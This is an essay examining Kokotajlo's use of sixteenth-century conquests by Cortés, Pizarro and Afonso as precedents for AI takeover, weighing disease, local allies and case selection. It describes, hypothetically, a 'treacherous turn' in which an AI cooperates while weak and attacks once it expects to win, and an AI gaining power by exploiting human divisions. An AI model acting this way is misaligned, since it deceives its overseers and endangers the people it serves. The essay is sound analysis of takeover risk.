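Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, disputes the claim that an AI system could take over the world only if it became more powerful than everyone else combined. It gives three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Pizarro conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Each began with a tiny fraction of the region's people and wealth.

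Kokotajlo also sees Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it expects to win. Atahualpa's experience fits this quite well. Xeres reports that Pizarro kept promising to be Atahualpa's friend and brother, even while hiding his soldiers around the square. Atahualpa could not have predicted from his past dealings with the Spaniards how they would behave when they had a chance to capture him.

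Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail, and did not think they proved anything about AI. Later, before reading more, he recorded his expectations in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He guessed that guns had mattered little to Cortés, and ranked steel armour first, then horses, steel weapons and guns, with 20% confidence in the exact order. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had learned a lot from history books but his overall opinion hadn't changed.

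One objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital during Cortés's campaign, and epidemics kept killing people across the Americas for generations. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed Atahualpa's father, Huayna Capac, and so caused the civil war that divided the empire. Pedro Pizarro calls it smallpox, but Robert McCaa and colleagues argued in 2004 that the evidence for smallpox in Peru that early is weak. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, who succeeded in a region that already had the same diseases as Europe. This is a good answer to the claim that disease was always necessary, but it doesn't show that Cortés or Francisco Pizarro could have won without it.

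Local allies are a more serious problem for the analogy. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that the idea of a handful of Spaniards conquering empires comes largely from the conquistadors themselves, who wrote to the king to claim rewards. They said little about the Africans and the far more numerous local people who fought beside them. Kokotajlo himself says that local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of these soldiers, believed they had used the Spaniards to help defeat their old enemies, the Aztecs.

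Kokotajlo can accept this, because an AI system might also find human allies. The cases would then show that a small group can win by joining and redirecting existing conflicts, rather than by overpowering everyone alone. An observer watching for this danger would need to track divisions among the people around the newcomer as well as the newcomer's own strength. Pedro Pizarro thought the same about Peru, writing that the Spaniards couldn't have won while Huayna Capac was alive, and that without the civil war they would have needed a thousand men when they couldn't have gathered five hundred.

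Restall also objects that the conquests were neither quick nor complete. Atahualpa's capture took half an hour, but four years later his half-brother Manco besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for months, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Elsewhere in the two empires, many people continued to live under their own local rulers for decades. A critic of Kokotajlo's post similarly argued that a conqueror has to keep committing soldiers to hold what it has taken. Kokotajlo answered that the conquerors quickly recruited new soldiers from the people they had defeated. Manco had been Pizarro's ally before he rebelled, so both are partly right. The slow pace of the wider conquest did not help Atahualpa, who was dead within a year of his capture.

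It is also unclear whether the Europeans were more capable in the sense of reasoning better. Restall gives most weight to disease, divisions among local peoples, and steel weapons. He also points out that the Spaniards were fighting far from their homes and families, while their opponents had fields and children to protect and more to lose from a long war. These are mainly advantages of position and equipment. The Spaniards did know more about this kind of encounter. They had been seizing local rulers in the Caribbean and Central America for decades, and Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor Moctezuma in 1519. The Incas had no comparable experience of Europeans. If Atahualpa had known what happened to Moctezuma, he might well have stayed out of the square.

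The analogy may therefore understate the danger from an AI system that really was much better at planning than people. It may also overstate the danger, because the system's makers would have records of its training and could test it, whereas Pizarro came from across an ocean with weapons the Inca had never seen, and they had no way to test him.

The choice of cases matters most. Three successes refute the claim that a small force can never conquer a large society, but they can't show how often such attempts succeed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, led more than 600 men to Florida in 1539, several times as many as Pizarro had taken into the mountains. He used the same weapons and often the same method of seizing local chiefs. He spent three years searching for another Peru and died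 beside the Mississippi. About half of his men survived, and they left no colony.
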